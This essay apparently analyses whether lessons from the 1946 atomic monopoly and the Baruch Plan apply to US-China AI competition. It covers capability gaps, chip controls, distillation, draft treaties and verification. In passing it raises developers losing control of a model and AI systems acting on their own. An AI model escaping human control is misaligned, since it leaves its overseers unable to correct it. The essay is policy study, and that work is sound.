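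The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members' review conferences ended without agreement in 2015, 2022 and 2026. At the 2026 conference, the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept, according to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

Iran accepted much wider inspection in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors found that it was complying, but Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran then began to exceed its limits. This is an example of the commitment problem, since one president's promise did not bind the next.

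Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them since (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nuclear sites were hit again in the war that began in February 2026. Iran now says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its fear is reasonable, because the attackers bombed plants the IAEA had been inspecting. But Iran would also have reason to keep inspectors out if it wanted to hide what survived, which may include much of the roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium it held before the first attack.

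## How closely does competition over AI resemble the atomic monopoly?

Lessons from 1946 apply to artificial intelligence only if the two races are alike in the ways that mattered then. One large difference is that no country has a monopoly on AI. The best American models, the programs behind chatbots and other AI systems, are only months ahead of the best Chinese ones, whereas the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

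### How far ahead are the Americans?

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights. American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

To measure the gap, testers give models the same benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, and find the American model that a Chinese one equals. The gap is the time between the two release dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation explains its method in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It estimates the ability of each model on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 per cent of the time. GLM-5.2,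 which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about level overall with a model that OpenAI had released the previous December. Britain's AI Security Institute reports similar tests of hacking skills in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, lists scores on this index of 163 for Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, and 158 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap is about four months of progress.

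Progress may have sped up since then. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January. That implies about two points a month, which would put Kimi K3 only two and a half months behind.

| Source of the estimate | Models behind the leaders | Gap |
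|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all skills | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Leading open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Calculated from SCSP, October 2026 | Kimi K3 | About 2½ to 4 months |

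The last figure may make Kimi K3 look more capable than it is. In a joint test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

Gaps given as percentages are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the gap at 2.7 per cent in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. But many benchmarks are now so easy that every good model scores near the maximum. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent on one set of school mathematics problems, but they scored 42 and 78 per cent on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

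The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic, for example, already had its Mythos model in February 2026, the month it released the weaker Opus 4.6. If an American company finishes a model in February and releases it in June, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in August, the releases are two months apart, but the American lead is six months. The Chinese government has to guess at the size of that lead, much as the Soviet government had to guess at the size of the American atomic stockpile.

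The gap between American and Chinese AI may now be widening. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences that restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. A nine-month gap would be less than a fifth of the time between the first American and Soviet atomic tests.

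A short lead could still matter a great deal. A year after its first test, the United States had only about nine bombs, because the material was hard to make. A company that has just trained a model can start running thousands of copies almost immediately if it has the chips. If the model had a decisive military ability that no other model had, its owner would have a monopoly for only a few months but could exploit it much faster than the United States could exploit its atomic monopoly.

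### Companies and governments

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so Truman could have stopped production by himself. Private companies develop most AI. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe put this first among seven differences between AI and atomic energy. A president who promised Beijing a slowdown would have to make several competing companies comply. These companies also have far more to lose than anyone did in 1946, when nobody was selling atomic power yet. The Next Web put private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

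Governments have become more involved since 2021, as the chip rules show, but they still don't own the leading models.

Zaidi and Dafoe also wrote that AI was much less secret than atomic energy. This is still true of Chinese models, but much less so of American ones. CAISI was able to download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers. Wallace called American ignorance of Soviet scientists' progress one of Moscow's two cards. Chinese companies that publish their best models give up much of that advantage. Publishing the models also makes control harder, because no treaty can recall copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

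### Are chips the new uranium?

The closest counterpart to uranium is the advanced chip. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which very few companies can make, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one, Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control chips in a way that they cannot control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain.

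The recent delays suggest that chips are a bottleneck. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but the new rules could delay it until 2027. The United States is using its position much as it used the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium in the 1940s. Groves's estimates left out the ore in Saxony, and an estimate of China's computing power based on American exports could similarly leave out the AI chips that China makes itself.

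Chips are a poorer counterpart to uranium once somebody has trained a model. Z.ai built its latest release on a model with 750 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 750 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a thief takes six kilograms of plutonium, good accounts may reveal the loss, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so there is no loss for accounts to reveal.

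Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Z.ai says that a new design lets its 750-billion-weight model match others about three to four times its size. If a treaty limited each developer to 10,000 chips and methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could stay within the limit and do work that used to take 80,000 chips. Centrifuges caused a similar problem by making enrichment plants smaller, but a bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material.

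Finally, a developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. SCSP reports Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies collected at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models, involving about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. These are one company's claims about its competitors, but Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also describes growing use of distillation in China and warns that it could undercut the chip controls. Espionage also saved Soviet scientists time, but the Soviet Union still had to find its own uranium.

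Distillation affects how long the lead would last if the Americans slowed down. In the online essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that Chinese developers produce themselves from those they derive from American chips and models. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States stops. If China can keep up its pace alone, it catches up in six months. If half its progress depends on American help and it loses that help, it needs a year.

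### Whether people can see the danger

After Hiroshima, nobody could seriously doubt that an atomic bomb would destroy a city. People still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and Zaidi and Dafoe described its accident risks as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming". Some of the danger can now be measured. For example, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and the model refused none of them. ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about AI, but they have no shared experience like Hiroshima.

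Such an experience may not help. Hiroshima made international control a serious policy in Washington, but it also led Stalin to order a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks later. An attack using AI might likewise show other governments a capability they lacked. An accident in which developers lost control of a model would be more likely to make both sides cautious, since neither could expect to gain from it.

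The American government in 1946 did not have to worry that its bombs would act on their own. Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI accidents to be harder to prevent because AI systems are complex and adaptive. A leader in AI may therefore want to slow down for its own safety, whatever its rivals do.

### Does the advantage level off?

The advantage from nuclear weapons levels off once both sides can retaliate after a surprise attack, which helped make the later arms treaties possible. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which the advantage from AI would level off in the same way. Epoch's index of AI capabilities has kept rising since then, but it is based on benchmark scores, which are a poor guide to military value. If the advantage from AI keeps growing, even a small violation of an AI agreement could be dangerous.

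But the atomic advantage had not levelled off in 1946 either, so in this respect AI resembles atomic energy in Baruch's time more than in the period of the later treaties. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues make a similar argument. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they doubt that the major powers will reach a broad AI agreement until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

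Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, propose a substitute for nuclear retaliation that they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They argue that if each side could sabotage the other's data centres, neither would dare try to dominate the other with a superhuman AI. This would work only if each side noticed the other's attempt in time and knew which data centres to attack. In the late 1940s the Americans did not know where most of the Soviet atomic plants were.

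### Critics of the comparison

Hatz cites several writers, including Kaushik, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero, who think AI and nuclear technology are too different for nuclear policy to be a useful guide. They point out that AI is useful throughout the economy and hard to detect, and that private companies play a leading part in it. Hatz replies that researchers mostly use the nuclear case for concepts, warnings and bold ideas, which don't require close similarity. She adds that researchers also learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

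This is a reasonable defence of studying the history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, which probably excluded some critics of the analogy. A stricter test is to check, for each lesson, whether the cause of the problem in 1946 is also present in AI.

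### Which lessons need a monopoly?

| Lesson from the 1940s | Does it need a monopoly? | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|---|
| The leader can stop all production by stopping its own | Yes | Rivals would keep working and could catch up within months |
| After a ban, a few hidden weapons could make one country dominant | Yes, because nobody else would have any | It applies only to models more powerful than those already in use |
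| Whoever makes the first concession risks a broken promise | No | It applies if the concession is hard to take back |
| A laggard distrusts terms that preserve the leader's advantage | No | It applies to limits that would keep China behind |
| Inspection can expose secrets or targets | No | Inspectors could reveal how a model works or where its data centre is |
| A laggard keeps building while it negotiates | No | Chinese companies have every reason to do this |

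Another lesson applies even if no one has a monopoly on AI, as long as the race is uneven. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) write in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that governments have found it hard to create central bodies for new technologies when a few states had much more at stake than the rest, or when knowledge was very unequal. They think both conditions hold for AI.

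A smaller lead, though, makes the leader more willing to take the first risk and the laggard less willing. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an arms race was worth 7 to the leader and 4 to the laggard. If a shorter lead makes it worth 5 to each and nothing else changes, a leader that goes first needs 75 per cent trust instead of 85. A laggard that goes first needs about 69 per cent instead of 62.5, because it gives up a better position by agreeing. A close race may also be more dangerous if there is no deal, since Stafford and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, found particular dangers in technology races between closely matched rivals.

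## What would an AI leader's offer need in order to be believed?

Soviet leaders never found out whether the Americans would have kept their side of the Baruch Plan, partly because the plan gave them little to test early on. A country leading in AI would face the same doubts if it asked a rival to limit its AI training. Researchers and company executives, rather than governments, have written the most detailed plans for such limits. The plans differ widely on which side acts first, what inspectors learn, whether the leader keeps building during the talks, and who judges a breach, all of which were disputed in 1946.

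### Binding limits and statements of principle

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, would cause human extinction if developers built it soon. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval.

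Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants binding rules at home and looser arrangements abroad. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic countries agree on limits, and that they then coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for American legislation. Amodei rejects a pause and would keep restricting chip exports to China.

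Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes much further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown by both countries.

Britain's Manchester Compact is closer to a statement of principle. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which includes the United States and China, to agree on it in 2027. Its core idea is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says the compact includes human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

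| | Draft superintelligence treaty | American legislation to slow AI | Pause, then negotiate | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it bind China? | Yes | No | Only if talks succeed | Probably not, since G20 declarations have no legal force |
| Who moves first? | Both together | The United States, slightly | The United States, by a lot | Nobody in particular |
| Does the leader keep building during talks? | Yes | Yes, more slowly | No | Yes |
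| Who judges a breach? | The United States and China, by consensus | An American agency | Left to the talks | Not settled |

Washington and Beijing could probably both sign the Compact, because it requires neither to give up anything specific. They have agreed on a principle before. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) notes that in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. But the American and Soviet governments also voted for the same four tasks in January 1946, and by June they disagreed about which to do first.

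Independent checks would also be hard to carry out today. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on stronger systems. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) adds that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain may therefore ask other countries for safeguards it has not yet required of its own companies.

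### Who stops building, and when

Once the draft treaty took effect, the United States and China would have the same 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to house them where inspectors could reach them. Neither would have to open its sites while the other waited. Both would keep the models they already had, so the leader would keep roughly the lead it had when training stopped.

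The path to the treaty is less reassuring. Scher and colleagues outline six stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. In the first three, the two countries would make joint declarations, exchange confidential lists of data centres and powerful systems, announce large training runs in advance and test ways of checking chips. Limits on training would begin only in the fourth. Both countries could therefore keep building stronger models while the talks lasted, an arrangement of the kind *Pravda* objected to in 1946. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system.

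Amodei would slow American companies without waiting for China. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that if the waiting periods began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, they would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has delayed its next big training run by six weeks. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

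Such small delays give Chinese officials very little evidence that the American government wants a deal, because a government determined to win the race could easily accept losing three days too. Amodei also argues that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. American officials gave Congress a similar assurance about the bomb in 1946, and it made their offer less attractive to Moscow.

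A full pause would be much more convincing because the leader would give up so much. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone today, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so a pause that long could erase the American lead. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as possible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues add in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing.

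But China would have to believe that the pause was real, and an outsider cannot see whether American researchers have stopped work. Evaluators inside the companies could check, as Amodei proposes, but China would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen only by Americans. It would need a say in choosing them, or at least a neutral team with the same access.

### Who judges a breach

Baruch wanted to punish violators by majority vote, without a veto. Scher and colleagues instead propose a council of the United States and China that acts only when both agree. China could never be outnumbered the way the Soviet Union was on the UNAEC. However, a surprise inspection of a suspicious site would also need the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Even if that country approved the inspection, it would have a say in who the inspectors were.

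The draft treaty makes up for this by letting governments act alone. A government with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. The country it attacked would have promised not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so an attacker on the council could block any finding against itself.

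Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Baruch's delegation also considered extending to cover the steps before an attack. The great powers would decide for themselves whether to use force, whatever the treaty's procedures, a result Acheson would probably have recognised. A country is unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate after an air strike on its most valuable data centres.

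### How to check a limit on training

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, because they thought such tools did not yet exist. Some parts of such tools already exist, at different levels of readiness.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it exposes |
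|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Usable now for large data centres, doubtful for small ones | Locations and capacity |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | The equipment exists, but the methods need more testing | Locations, and code and data if inspectors repeat the work |
| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip is doing, without a visit | Two to five years away in a form that could resist a government | Potentially very little |

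Chip counts would begin with sales records. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, so inspectors could compare a few companies' records with what each country declared. They would look for missing chips, and for those that China makes itself, by tracking electricity use and studying satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

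On the paper's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that the draft allows, so a hidden site with 1,000 would reach that limit in less than 12 days. A run a hundred times larger would take the same site more than three years, but 10,000 hidden chips could finish it in about four months. Inspectors who could find only the large sites would therefore prevent the largest runs but miss many smaller violations.

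Inspectors also need to know whether chips are training a model or running one, because the draft would restrict training new models but still let people run old ones. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model together need much faster connections than chips running a finished model, because they constantly exchange results. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables and check that nobody had replaced them.

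Inspectors could also ask operators to declare each job and then repeat samples of it. Suppose an operator divides a month's work into 1,000 pieces and misreports 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 pieces chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false report. This works only for chips the inspectors know about.

On-chip mechanisms would report on a chip's work, and some could switch the chip off remotely. Scher and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand tampering by the chips' owners. Until better versions exist, they would keep inspectors in the data centres or have the chips turned off.

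None of these methods can yet confirm compliance without revealing where the data centres are. Under the draft, each country would register the location and number of its chips and gather them into fewer places, partly so that others could disable them if necessary. A Chinese general could reasonably call that register a map of targets, as Vyshinsky called the uranium surveys, especially since the treaty allows air strikes. On-chip reports might eventually let a country prove what its chips were doing without revealing where they were, but inspectors would first have to know that the country had declared them all.

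Models are easier to protect, because inspectors can measure power and network traffic without seeing a model's weights. But for training runs between its two thresholds, the draft would require developers to show inspectors all their code and data and hand over copies of the model on request. Article XIII is meant to keep governments from getting models they did not train, yet Article X requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing. Negotiators would have to resolve this conflict before any company agreed to take part.

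Research would be the hardest activity to check. Every year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient, and would have American and Chinese officials interview the researchers who could do it. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. But an interviewer who knew enough to recognise forbidden work could also learn a rival's best ideas.

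### What China might accept

The Chinese government's public position on AI is mostly about equality. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed using technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither proposal included a limit on training. An offer to share the benefits of AI would fit this position much better than one that kept China behind.

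Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should seek a mutual one by threatening to throttle trade. The threat might persuade Beijing to negotiate, but each round of pressure may leave the United States with less to threaten next time. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the American chip controls of October 2022 greatly strengthened China's drive to make its own technology.

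American advocates of a deal often cite the arms agreements with Moscow, but that precedent may not appeal to Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls mentioning American–Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting there. A counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This was one person's informal remark, not official policy, but it suggests that a lagging country may judge an agreement by what later happened to a country that signed one.

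The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that talks on AI require mutual self-interest, not trust. Self-interest is enough to start talks, and Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But self-interest does not solve the commitment problem in a deal carried out over several years.

### A worked offer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading country has a million advanced chips and its rival has 200,000. The leader's models are six months ahead. The leader offers its rival access to those models, and 100,000 chips to run them on, in return for limits on training that will eventually bind both countries. The deal takes a year to carry out.

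| Months | An order like that of 1946 | A reciprocal order |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The laggard registers all its chips and admits inspectors. The leader shares safety research. | Both stop large training runs and admit inspectors to their biggest data centres, which the other already knows about. The leader gives access to its current models. |
| 4–6 | The laggard stops large training runs. The leader continues its own. | Both register half of their other chips. The leader delivers 50,000 chips. |
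| 7–9 | The leader gives access to its models. | Both register the rest. The leader delivers another 50,000 chips. |
| 10–12 | The leader delivers 100,000 chips and stops large training runs. | Both make the limits permanent and allow searches for hidden sites. |

Now suppose the deal collapses after six months.

| | An order like that of 1946 | A reciprocal order |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage | Nine months | Six months |
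| What the laggard has lost | The secrecy of all its sites, and three months of training | The secrecy of some sites, and six months of training |
| What the laggard has gained | Some safety research | 50,000 chips, and whatever it learned from the leader's models |
| What the leader has lost | Very little | The secrecy of some sites, six months of training, and 50,000 chips |

If the steps follow an order like that of 1946, the leader gains three months on the laggard and learns where all the laggard's data centres are. A leader that never meant to share anything would also carry out the first half, so the laggard gets no evidence about whether to trust it. In the reciprocal order, the leader gives up something valuable in the first three months, which a dishonest leader would be much less willing to do.

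The reciprocal order exposes the leader to cheating instead. If the laggard secretly kept up its full pace for those six months, it would draw level, but if it managed only a tenth of that pace on hidden chips, it would gain less than three weeks. So at the start, the leader only needs enough inspection to notice if most of the laggard's chips are still training.

The leader could also protect itself by keeping the 100,000 chips in its own data centres, instead of selling them, and letting the laggard use them over the internet. It could then cut off access if the deal failed, but it could also do so for any other reason. In 2026 the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese technology companies, according to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* (2026), and in November it tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips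 abroad. After both decisions, a Chinese official would be unwise to depend on rented American computing power.

A neutral country might be a better host for the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important equipment in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if a government left the treaty. They also mention switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips. Either arrangement would give the laggard some protection against a leader that changed its mind, though either country could also use the switches at the start of a war.

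### Why a leader might refuse

Reciprocity could help the laggard catch up even if nobody cheated. In the example, the laggard has a quarter more chips after six months, and it could use the leader's answers to train its own models as soon as the deal collapsed. The leader could reduce this risk by offering only models it had already released and by connecting the chips with cables too slow for training. But each precaution would make the offer less valuable, and the laggard could replace the cables once the deal collapsed.

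The leader may also prefer to keep its lead. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. If Amodei is right, the United States can gain the time it needs without offering China anything.

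Lifland disagrees because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. In his view, keeping the lead would not make the United States safe. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also argues that a slowdown by one country alone would fail, and cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Many of them might still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

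Much therefore depends on how dangerous the leader thinks its own systems are. Truman's bombs could not act by themselves, so he risked little by waiting for better terms. An American president who shared Lifland's fears would have a strong reason to make a reciprocal offer, and would not need to trust China as much to take the first step. But the president would also have to convince Beijing that the next administration would share those fears.
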